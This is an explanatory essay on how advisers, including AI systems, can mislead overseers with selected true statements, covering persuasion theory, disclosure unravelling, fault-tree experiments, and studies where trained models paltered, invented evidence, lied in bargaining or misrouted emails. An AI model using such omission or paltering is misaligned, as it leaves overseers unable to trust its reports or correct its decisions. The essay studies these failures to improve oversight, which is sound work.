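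The test that gets the prosecutor a 60% conviction rate leaves the judge exactly on the borderline, so if she were even slightly sensitive to wording, a framing check might well reveal a change in her verdict. He could avoid this by choosing a test that leaves a margin. One that makes her two-thirds sure of guilt still yields convictions in 45% of cases, well above the 30% he would get if she knew the full truth.

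A stricter judge is harder to steer. If a share p of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only at a probability of t or more, where t is higher than p, the same reasoning gives a maximum conviction rate of p/t. A judge who requires 90% certainty convicts at most 33% of defendants, slightly more than the 30% who are guilty. For the water board, which starts at a probability of 50% and approves at 75%, the maximum is 67%.

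The prosecutor's power also depends on the verdict being all or nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that he gains nothing from a judge whose response is proportional to her belief. If she imposed a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever he investigated, because her average belief always stays at 30%. Asking overseers for probabilities might therefore help, but somebody usually has to turn the probability into a decision, which brings back a threshold.

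It is less clear how well this applies outside the example, because the prosecutor needs to know what the judge believes at the start, and often he won't. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the court has convicted whenever it thought the probability of guilt was at least 50%, and acquitted otherwise, the share of guilty defendants could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The paper works out which investigations hold up best under that uncertainty. In *bayesian persuasion*, an online discussion about applying the theory to persuasive AI, one participant doubted that anyone could list all the relevant possibilities in most real cases. But a presenter can gain something without the perfect test. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes the typical outcome as partial transparency, which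 a presenter can reach by trial and error.

The assumption that he tells the truth may be the least realistic one for AI systems. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to play prosecutors in Old Bailey cases, rewarding them almost entirely for how far they moved an AI juror towards conviction. When the juror began at 10%, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. A framing check would miss these as well, since an invented witness can appear in every wording. Wei and colleagues could count the inventions because each case came with a fixed list of evidence. Their list of eleven misaligned strategies does not separately include omitting evidence, so the study shows little about how often the models did that.

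Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, unlike the misled water board, has no false beliefs. The board thinks a plan is 94% likely to be sound when it is only 20% likely on the full record, and the six missing inspections would correct that belief. The judge thinks the people she convicts are 50% likely to be guilty, and exactly half of them are. The prosecutor has still steered her verdicts, and she gains nothing from his investigation. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. She would need a different test to be better informed, and the prosecutor decides which tests to run.

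## Can a judge work out what has been left out?

The water board that reached 94% confidence on four favourable inspections made the elementary mistake of treating them as though nobody had picked them. Suppose its members instead know that engineers made ten inspections and that each was either favourable or unfavourable. An adviser who wants approval has no reason to hide good results, so the six missing from the report must be unfavourable. The board's confidence then falls to 20%, the same level it would have reached by seeing the full record.

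If judges can usually infer what has been left out, the framing check's failure to detect omissions matters much less, because the judge will already have allowed for whatever is missing. Economists have worked out when this reasoning succeeds, and psychologists have tested whether people actually do it.

### How silence gives the presenter away

In 1981, the economist Sanford Grossman published one version of the argument, and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* presented another. Suppose every repair plan has a grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely, and each adviser knows the grade of its own plan. An adviser can prove the grade to the board or say nothing, but cannot fake it. The adviser wants the board to think the grade is as high as possible, while the board wants to judge it accurately.

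1. Suppose at first that every adviser stays silent. The board can only guess the average grade, which is 3.
2. An adviser with a grade 5 plan does better by proving it, so it discloses.
3. Silence now comes only from grades 1 to 4, which average 2.5. An adviser with a 4 would rather prove it than let the board assume 2.5.
4. The remaining silent grades average 2, so an adviser with a 3 discloses.
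5. Grades 1 and 2 average 1.5, so an adviser with a 2 discloses as well.
6. Only grade 1 is left, and the board reads silence as the worst possible news.

In Milgrom's version of what economists call unravelling, buyers expect anything a salesman withholds about his product to be unfavourable. They don't have to know much about the product, as long as they understand what the salesman knows and what he wants.

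The argument assumes, among other things, that the presenter cannot lie and that disclosure costs nothing. The AI prosecutors in the experiments by Wei and colleagues could lie, and they invented evidence. To see why the cost of disclosure matters, suppose that a plan's quality can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that proving it costs the adviser the equivalent of 0.05, perhaps for an independent certificate. If advisers stay silent when their plan's quality is below some level t, the board values a silent adviser's plan at t/2, the average for that group. An adviser whose plan is at t gets t − 0.05 by disclosing and t/2 by staying silent. These are equal when t is 0.1, so advisers don't disclose the quality of the worst tenth of plans.

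The board also has to know which verdict the adviser wants. Suppose half of all advisers want approval and hide grades 1 and 2, while the other half want refusal and hide grades 4 and 5. The hidden grades average 3, the same as all grades together, so the board cannot infer from an adviser's silence whether the plan is better or worse than usual. This could be a problem with AI systems, because overseers may not know which verdict a system's training has led it to favour.

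These problems are manageable if the burden is small and the adviser's aim is obvious. Three other problems are harder to dismiss. The adviser may have had nothing to disclose, the board may be too trusting, or the board may never have thought of the missing consideration.

### When the presenter may have had nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to publish information such as earnings forecasts. Publishing a forecast may move the share price without changing what the company will earn, so unravelling should force managers to publish it. Economists take from his work the explanation that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news.

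To see how much this protects a presenter, suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but that the adviser has only a 50% chance of knowing it. An adviser who doesn't know cannot prove its ignorance. Let t be the quality at which an informed adviser is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. The board can meet silence for two reasons:

- The adviser knows nothing. This has a probability of 1/2, and the average quality of such plans is 1/2.
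- The adviser knows that the quality is below t and hides it. This has a probability of t/2, and the average quality is t/2.

The board's best estimate of a silent plan is the average of these, weighted by probability:

(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2(1 + t)).

An adviser at t is indifferent, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The unravelling therefore stops there, less than two-thirds of the way down, and informed advisers hide everything below it.

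The board in this example reasons perfectly and is right on average, but it overrates some plans and underrates others. It values every plan at 0.41 when the adviser says nothing. Its suspicion protects it only partly, because plans whose advisers are deliberately hiding what they know have an average quality of 0.21, about half the board's estimate. Its suspicion also makes it underrate plans from honest advisers who know nothing, which average 0.5.

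Concealment also shrinks slowly as the board becomes surer that the adviser is informed. If p is the probability that the adviser knows the quality, the same steps give

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

At p = 90%, advisers hide everything below 0.24. At 99%, they still hide the worst 9%, and nine out of ten silent advisers are hiding bad news. But the possibility that a silent adviser honestly doesn't know is enough to stop the rest of the reasoning from working.

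The ten inspections run into the same trouble if the board doesn't know that there were ten. Suppose it thinks engineers were equally likely to have made four inspections or ten, and that the adviser reports every favourable result and no unfavourable ones. As before, a sound plan passes each inspection two times in three and an unsound plan one time in three. The chance of seeing exactly four favourable results is then:

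| | Four inspections made | Ten inspections made | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is sound | 19.8% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| Plan is unsound | 1.2% | 22.8% | 12.0% |

The two averages are almost equal, so the board should be about 51% confident that the plan is sound. If there were ten inspections, that is a much better estimate than 94%, and the board would refuse the plan because it requires 75%. But it would also refuse an honest adviser whose engineers made only four inspections and found nothing wrong, even though four clean results out of four justify 94% confidence. The board could tell the two cases apart if it knew how many inspections took place, even if it never saw the results.

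*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* argues more generally that unravelling stops working when the judge is unsure what the presenter knows. One of its examples is Alberto Gonzales, the former United States Attorney General, whose motives as a witness are still unclear some ten years later. A witness who says he can't remember may have forgotten or may be hiding something, and the listener has to allow for both. Similarly, an AI adviser that reports no simulation of an earthquake may have run one and left out an unfavourable result, or may never have run one.

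### Are people suspicious enough?

Unravelling also requires the judge to treat silence as bad news, and many people don't do this enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested for unravelling in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were right on average.

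The receivers' choices matched what they said they believed about undisclosed information, but many had wrongly concluded from silence that the information was better than it was. This makes it harder to blame the result on careless choices.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers did not get repeated feedback. Overseers are likely to lack such feedback when they judge work they can't check. A board that approves a dam repair may wait decades to learn whether the repair was sound, and even then it may not learn what the adviser left out.

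A few trusting judges can also spoil unravelling for everyone else. Suppose that the adviser always knows the quality of its plan and wants to raise the board's average estimate. Half of the members read silence as it deserves. The others assume that a plan with no proof of quality is ordinary, so they rate it 0.5. If advisers hide everything below t, the suspicious members estimate t/2, and the board's average is

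1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × t/2 = 1/4 + t/4.

Setting this equal to t gives t = 1/3, so advisers hide the worst third of plans. The suspicious members correctly estimate that these hidden plans are worth 1/6 on average, but the board as a whole acts as though they are worth 1/3. In general, if a share s of the members are trusting, advisers hide every plan worth less than s/(1 + s). With one trusting member in ten, they still hide the worst 9%.

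This trust is hard to explain as a failure to realise how much is missing, because it seems to persist even when people are told they have heard only one side. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) asked participants to read about legal disputes and predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. Participants knew that the jurors had read both sides' arguments. All participants read the same background summary, but some also read both sides' arguments, while others read only the plaintiff's or only the defendant's and were told repeatedly that they had heard only one side.

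The researchers made the task about as favourable to the participants as they could. They chose at random which side each participant saw, and nobody had a stake in the dispute. The arguments added no facts to the background and were written to be easy to predict from it. In one case, a union representative sued a drugstore for having him arrested when he refused to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Participants could learn from the background, without reading the store's arguments, that the union contract let the store make that demand.

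In the first experiment, 137 students judged six cases. Those who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's arguments and 11.3 among those who read both. A later experiment with 203 students replaced the written arguments with videos of actors playing the lawyers, each speaking for nearly four minutes. The gap between the two one-sided groups grew from about 3 votes to nearly 5.

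Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. People who know less should give wider ranges, but those who had heard only one side gave slightly narrower ones. In the first experiment their ranges averaged 10.4 votes, compared with 11.1 for people who had read both sides. In the video experiment the averages were 7.9 and 8.6. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people feel confident when the evidence is consistent, and evidence from one side is usually more consistent than evidence from both.

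People who saw only one side were not accurate enough to justify their extra confidence. In the first experiment, those who read only the plaintiff's side missed the true share of votes by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for those who read both sides. Those who read only the defendant's side did no worse than those who read both. In the video experiment, the one-sided groups were slightly less accurate, but the difference could have been due to chance.

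Some of the lean might be reasonable. A reader who finds the plaintiff's arguments stronger than she expected has learned something about the dispute and should raise her estimate a little. A final experiment suggests that this is not the main explanation. Before half the participants made a prediction, the researchers asked them whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The question gave them no information about the dispute, but it cut the gap between the two groups from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, people rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker than those they had seen. It seems that they could allow for the other side's arguments but didn't until they were asked about them.

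This is encouraging for the water board, because it could ask itself the same question with almost no effort. The question is less useful to a board that doesn't know there is another side. Even with the question, a gap of 2.7 votes out of 20 remained in cases the researchers had made easy.

The lean was largest when jurors divided almost evenly and smallest when they were nearly unanimous. It was also larger when both sides had persuasive arguments. An overseer most needs to hear everything in these cases. Hearing only one side can make a close decision look clear enough to pass a framing check, as with the four favourable inspections.

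### When there is no silence to notice

In all these experiments, people knew what kind of information they were missing. A judge may not, and she can't suspect that a subject has been left out if it has never occurred to her.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how dams and levees give people a false sense of security and encourage them to build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss can be larger than before the dam. A board that has only thought about whether dams hold would not notice that a report omits who will move in downstream.

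Suppose a plan gets a score from 0 to 10 for strength and another for its effect on building downstream. The adviser proves that the plan scores 8 for strength and doesn't mention the second score, which is 1. A board that cares about both would assume the missing score is 0 and give the plan 8 out of 20, but a board that has never considered the downstream effect would give it 8 out of 10. If the plan had scored 9 on its downstream effect, the adviser would have mentioned it. So the second board tends to learn about new considerations only when they favour the plan.

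Economists call this unawareness. It differs from uncertainty because a board that is uncertain about building downstream can at least assign it a probability. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) proved that when players reason cautiously about each other, unravelling occurs if everyone is aware of everything relevant, but may not occur if someone is unaware of something relevant.

Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested this in an experiment. A seller knew the quality of a product and could disclose verifiable information about it to a buyer, who then decided how many units to buy. Quality had two dimensions, and some buyers knew about both while others knew about only one. Theory predicts unravelling in the first group but not in the second, and the results matched. However, the difference arose because some sellers naively mentioned the dimension that buyers hadn't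 heard of and confused them, which is not quite the reason the theory gives. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the idea that sellers exploit what buyers have never considered.

A careful judge might protect herself by assuming that every list is incomplete and reserving some probability for causes she hasn't thought of. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people do this. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to organise the ways something can go wrong. The experiment's tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief such as vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems.

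College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Some saw the whole tree, while others saw a version with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned that the listed categories probably did not cover every possibility, which was why the tree had a branch for other problems. If people noticed what was missing, they should have moved all of its probability to that branch. The researchers later repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues give these results:

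| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | Correct share for "other" | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

"Correct" means consistent with the answers of people who saw the full tree. The students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% to "other", so those in the first row moved only about a sixth of the missing probability to "other". They spread most of the rest over the branches still in the diagram. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

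Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In their data, though, the mechanics did a little better, moving about 40% of the missing probability to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so this difference could easily be chance. Even so, mechanics who have spent years repairing ignition systems might have been expected to notice that the diagram left out the ignition system.

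The researchers found the same pattern in a second study, which also asked people how likely a car was to fail to start for any reason. Those who saw a shortened tree gave lower estimates. So an adviser that lists only three of the six ways a dam could fail might make the dam seem safer, without saying anything false about those three.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations for why people underestimate "other", each with different consequences for oversight. One is availability, meaning that people judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind, and the missing causes don't. If so, distrusting the adviser won't help much, because a suspicious judge still has to think of the ignition. Another is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important, and they might look harder if they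 had reason to doubt it.

The third explanation is that the branches are ambiguous. Someone who remembers a loose ignition wire may not know whether it belongs under "battery" or "other", so she may count it under a branch that is still on the page. This could account for part of the result in the table, but not for the lower estimates in the second study, since moving a cause from one branch to another leaves the total unchanged.

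An AI adviser could make these difficulties worse if it knows of more ways for a dam to fail than the board does. But human experts also miss things when no AI is involved. A congressional committee blamed the 1976 collapse of the Teton Dam in Idaho on engineers who were certain they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction. Slovic and colleagues add that engineers of the time typically did not calculate failure probabilities for new dams, although about 1 in 300 failed when the reservoir first filled.

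A figure like 1 in 300 is useful to a judge who doesn't know what she has missed, because it counts failures from every cause, including those nobody thought to list. If the causes of failure an adviser listed for a new dam added up to a risk of 1 in 10,000 during the first filling, the board could ask why this dam should be more than thirty times safer than the rest, even if it had no idea which cause was missing.

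## How far do true but selected statements mislead, and do AI systems use them?

A developer who wants to build shops on a piece of land can mislead its owner without telling a lie. If the owner asks about commercial plans, the developer can reply that it has only ever built homes. This is true, but the owner will probably conclude that the developer wants to build more homes. Land for homes is worth less than land for shops, so the owner will accept a lower price.

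*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as using true statements to create a false impression. The paper distinguishes it from lying by commission, which is saying something false, and lying by omission, which is staying silent while someone holds a mistaken belief. Paltering usually involves leaving something out too, but the speaker also makes true statements that mislead. The water board's adviser was paltering if it deliberately reported the four favourable inspections and hid the six unfavourable ones.

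### How well paltering works on people

Rogers and colleagues tested the developer's reply in face-to-face negotiations. Each of 80 students played the landowner and met a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for homes but more than $60 million for commercial buildings, and owners earned a larger bonus for a higher price. The researchers told the owners to ask directly about commercial development. Some buyers admitted they planned it, some lied, and some said they had only ever developed residential property.

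| Buyer's reply | Owners who thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price owners would accept | Buyer's honesty, as rated by owners who had learned the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter cost owners about $7 million compared with the truth. It did slightly less damage than the lie, but the differences between the two could all be due to chance. Before they learned the truth, owners trusted buyers who paltered about as much as buyers who were honest.

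A direct question is usually good protection against omission. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never mentioned the fault to buyers who didn't ask about faults, but were far more likely to admit it when asked directly. A seller can still avoid the question by paltering, because a true statement on a related subject sounds like an answer.

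Paltering also seems to be common. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, and 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, compared with 21% who said they lied outright that often. About a third thought they were being honest when they paltered, compared with 5% when they lied.

These survey figures need some caution. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about who collected the paper's data, three of its authors say their co-author Francesca Gino helped collect the survey data. Gino has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. The same three say she did not help collect the data for the experiments, and one of them, Todd Rogers, has posted the survey data online.

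The experiments also suggest that people palter readily. In one, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A potential buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either tell the truth or lie. Others could either tell the truth or palter by saying how smoothly the car drove and how well it had started in the cold. The lie gave an 80% chance of earning a one-dollar bonus, the palter 60% and the truth 30%. Although paltering was less likely to earn the bonus than lying, 71% of those who could palter chose to, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

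People who palter rate their own honesty much higher than their targets do. They can point out that each statement was true, even though the target remembers the false impression. In a further experiment, 98 pairs negotiated the land sale by online chat, and the researchers instructed some buyers to palter. These buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, but the sellers rated it at 2.8 once they learned about the expected commercial development.

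Some buyers in that experiment were told to answer accurately and directly, without lying. One in five paltered anyway, and only about half answered honestly. Telling an adviser to be truthful may therefore protect a water board less than it expects, because the adviser can mislead it using only true statements.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

A misleading news story can reach millions of people, far more than a negotiator can. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how much stories on Facebook reduced Americans' intentions to get a COVID-19 vaccine. It compared stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about the vaccine.

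The total impact of a story depends on how many people see it and how much it changes each person's mind. The researchers had view counts for 13,206 links about vaccines but could not test every one in an experiment, so they proceeded roughly as follows.

1. Show a sample of stories to participants in experiments, 18,725 people in all, and measure how their intentions to get vaccinated change.
2. Find out which features of a story predict the change. The best predictor was how strongly the story implied that the vaccine was harmful to health.
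3. Use ratings from the public and machine learning to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 links.
4. Multiply each link's predicted effect by its number of views, and add up the results for flagged and unflagged stories separately.

Flagged falsehoods did more harm per view than unflagged stories, but far fewer people saw the flagged falsehoods, so their total impact was smaller. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes the researchers' conclusion that flagged misinformation had 46 times less impact than unflagged content that encouraged scepticism.

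A less persuasive story can do more harm than a more persuasive one if enough people see it. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, describes a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine. More than 50 million Facebook users saw the article, and it had over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined. If each view of flagged content did three times as much harm as a view of the article, the article would still have done about twice as much harm in total.

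The article was true, so a fact-checker had no false claim to flag. Readers needed some idea of how many people die in any two weeks. Suppose that 10 million adults of working age get a vaccine, and that 2 in every 1,000 of them would die in a normal year. About 770 would die within two weeks of the injection even if the vaccine did nothing. A newspaper could report these deaths for months without printing anything false.

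The estimate of 46 has several weaknesses. It rests on predicted changes in people's intention to get vaccinated, and the researchers did not observe who actually did. The study counted only posts with links, according to Vaccine Nation, which summarises it. Some of the unflagged stories may have contained falsehoods that fact-checkers missed, so the figure doesn't isolate true statements. Facebook also limits the spread of posts that fact-checkers rate false, which may explain part of the difference in reach.

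A check that targets one kind of error can miss others. If Facebook's policy did hold back the falsehoods, it still left readers with misleading but true content. Similarly, a board that screens out reports whose effect depends on their wording will still see those whose effect depends on selected facts.

### AI systems trained to please

The Tribune story could mislead even if nobody at the paper intended harm. AI systems can also learn to mislead with true statements without anyone intending harm. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters prefer. If a rater can't see what an answer leaves out, the training can reward a pleasant but misleading answer over a disappointing honest one.

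In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated online shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer chose between three products but could see only their prices, and had to ask an AI assistant about their features. The assistant had a table of these features, sometimes with gaps. The researchers compared assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

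In one scenario, the customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two cleaners had one, at $302 and $363. The table did not specify the filter type of the third, which cost $268. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly recommended the $302 cleaner. Afterwards, it recommended the $268 one as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its other features, adding that the cord meant the customer need not worry about battery life. It did not mention that it had no information about the filter.

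Liang and colleagues report that paltering rose by 57.8% after the training. They probably mean percentage points, but they don't specify. Customers gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80% of the trained assistant's answers, a much larger share than before training.

The researchers then estimated how much paltering harmed customers. They scored each purchase by how well it served the customer and compared conversations with and without paltering, controlling for three other kinds of misleading language. Before RLHF, purchases scored 0.49 points lower when the conversation included paltering. After RLHF, they scored 0.89 points lower, the largest difference among the four kinds. Paltering also became more frequent, which multiplies the harm, as views multiplied persuasive effect in the Facebook study. Even if the 57.8% rise in frequency is only a relative increase, the estimated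 total harm nearly triples (1.578 × 0.89 / 0.49 ≈ 2.9).

Some of this increase may come from bad products rather than from paltering, because the researchers didn't assign palters to conversations at random. The trained assistant may have paltered more often when the product lacked something important, and customers have the most to lose in those conversations.

The assistant also told more outright falsehoods. When the table stated that a product lacked the requested feature, Llama-3-8b, one of the two trained models, claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the table had no information about the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

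Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still largely had the right information after training but had become less committed to reporting it. They asked the model separately whether each feature was present, and used the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" to measure how likely it considered the feature to be. These estimates correlated much more weakly with its claims to customers after training.

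These numbers may well not hold for current systems. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which are small and long superseded, and their training rewarded a customer's immediate reaction more directly than a careful developer would. Paltering also rose less in two other sets of scenarios, by 7.9% for consumer advice and 4.1% for political questions.

The measurement of paltering is also shaky. Another language model, o3-mini, did the grading. When the researchers asked people to make the same judgement about 30 answers, the human raters' agreement on paltering was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI grader matched the majority of the human raters 70% of the time, and always did so when at least 80% of them agreed.

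Agreement may have been low because the raters saw only the customer's question and the assistant's answer, not the hidden information that the assistant had. Overseers share this problem. Someone who reads that a vacuum cleaner is affordable and easy to empty can't tell whether this is a fair description or a palter. In a follow-up, 300 people saw the AI grader's reasoning, and individual raters agreed with its verdicts on paltering 92% of the time. But Liang and colleagues warn that seeing the reasoning probably influenced them.

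Even without extra training, models told to serve both the user and an institution with its own goals used all the forms of misleading language more often. GPT-4o-mini paltered, or misled with true statements, about 10 percentage points more often. It also paltered more when asked to reason step by step before answering.

### Persuasion by newer systems

Experiments on political persuasion suggest that factual claims are one of the main ways AI systems persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that packing answers with factual claims persuaded people more than tailoring the message to each person or using a larger model. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so some of the claims that persuaded people were false. Other researchers found that AI systems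 swayed voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Facts ought to persuade people, so this is partly good news. But a capable model can quickly produce a long list of facts for either side of most questions. Brenner and colleagues' participants failed to allow for the missing side even when they knew they had heard only one, and a person talking to a persuasive model may not know that they are hearing only one side.

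*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models were more persuasive than political consultants and people with an incentive to persuade. These results suggest that a presenter could have a lot of influence, though people can be persuaded without being misled.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate the two. They define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health.

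Participants stated their opinion on a topic, learned more about it and then stated their opinion again. Some chatted with a model that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side, while a control group read information cards. In one version the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants could also act on their final view, for example by committing money.

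The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. Perhaps obvious techniques put people off, or the choice of arguments may have accounted for most of the effect. Either way, a board can't assume that a report with few manipulative phrases is safe.

The cards in the control group favoured one side too, so a comparison with that group measures what a conversation adds to a one-sided selection of facts, not how much the selection itself misleads.

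Akbulut and colleagues first released some of these results with Gemini 3's model card, a document that a developer publishes alongside a new model. This is useful progress, but their measure covers manipulative techniques in general, so a developer could report a low rate without having tested how often the model omits important information.

A more recent test by Zaman, Nordby and Heiding comes somewhat closer to omission. Their 2026 workshop poster, *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, defines manipulation to include withholding information as well as distorting it. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In one task, the models sorted a user's email, so a model could mislead the user by misrouting a message, without writing anything that could be rephrased. The researchers measured how much more often a model misrouted certain target messages than harmless ones, and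 called the difference suppression.

How much the models suppressed depended mainly on their instructions, which ranged from an explicit ban on manipulation to explicit permission. Changing these instructions had about six times as much effect as changing how far manipulation would help the model succeed. In a separate bargaining task, none of the six models lied under the ban. With minimal instructions, the rate of lying ranged from 1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

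An explicit ban on paltering (misleading people with true statements) is easy to add, so a board should include one in its adviser's instructions. It may not stop the practice, since the human buyers told to be honest often paltered anyway. In Zaman and colleagues' tests, reminding a model that it would be graded on accuracy had little effect.

A board also can't pick a trustworthy adviser by checking how a model behaves in some other job. Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship). Rankings of only six models are noisy, so the study could have missed a modest tendency for some models to manipulate more across tasks.

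### When does withholding count as deception?

A useful report has to leave some things out. The water board doesn't need to know the colour of the control-room walls, and a model should decline to repeat a customer's credit-card number. Communications of the ACM's *The Reasons AI May Act Secretive* contrasts the credit-card case with one in which a software engineer asks a model about security warnings and gets an incomplete answer. There may be good reasons to keep attackers from learning the details of vulnerabilities, but the engineer may be the person who could fix them.

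An incomplete answer is less likely to mislead the engineer if she knows that it is incomplete. If the model states that it can't discuss some of the vulnerabilities, she can look elsewhere, but if it lists three and stops, she may believe that there are only three. An open refusal also gives a judge reason for the suspicion that unravelling requires. Open refusals are therefore rarely deceptive, but a silent omission can be if the presenter knows that the missing fact would probably change the verdict.

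People also judge misleading someone more harshly if that person asked about the subject. Rogers and colleagues had 255 people imagine that they had misled a car buyer about the engine. They rated the ethics of their conduct 2.7 out of 7 if the buyer had asked about the engine, and 3.4 if the buyer had asked only about dents. Whether someone asked is a poor standard for oversight, because a board can't ask about something it has never considered. It may be a reasonable standard for used-car sales, where both sides know they are bargaining.

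Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as deliberately causing false beliefs, but it is difficult to establish what a language model intends. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, count an answer as deceptive if it systematically misleads to serve some goal other than informing the user. They had another model look for evidence of this in the answers and the written reasoning behind them. When the instructions did not request anything false, it flagged between 8% and 57% of answers as deceptive on two sets of questions, depending on which model was answering, and almost none on a third set.

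Asad and colleagues also found that models often rate their own deceptive answers as unlikely to be true. Low ratings identified deceptive answers well in several of their tests, and nearly perfectly in some where the researchers had told the model to answer falsely. But the method works only if the model gives its deceptive answer a low rating. A model that reports four favourable inspections could correctly rate every sentence as true, so the test would probably miss a palter. An overseer might do better to ask the model how likely the plan is to be sound and compare the answer with the impression its report gives.

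The adviser's intentions hardly matter for the water board's immediate decision, because the dam is no safer if the adviser left out the crack by mistake. Intentions matter more for what the board does afterwards. If the omission was an oversight, the board can ask for the missing inspection and carry on, but if the adviser left out the crack to get approval, the board has reason to doubt everything else in the report.

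### Would rewording have exposed these statements?

None of these studies included a framing check, but the statements give some clues about what one would have found, because some palters depend on a particular phrase and others on a missing fact.

President Bill Clinton gave an example of the first kind in a January 1998 television interview, which Rogers and colleagues quote. Jim Lehrer asked whether he had had a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky. Clinton replied that there "is not" one, which was true because it had ended months before. If he had said that there was currently no sexual relationship, many viewers would have wondered about the past. A framing check that included the version with "currently" might well have caught the palter.

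The vacuum cleaner is a similar case. The assistant had no information about the filter, so it could just as accurately have said that the $268 cleaner may not meet the customer's requirement. This would have made the customer much more likely to ask about the filter or pay $34 more for a cleaner that certainly had one. A framing check can therefore sometimes catch paltering, especially when the paltering relies on vague words such as "may".

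But rewording would probably not have helped the landowners. "We have only ever developed residential property" means the same as "we have never developed anything except residential property", and both suggest that the developer will build more homes. Nor would it help readers of the Tribune story to read that a doctor was vaccinated two weeks before he died instead of that he died two weeks after he was vaccinated. Both wordings of the first statement leave out the developer's plan, and both wordings of the second leave out the normal death rate.

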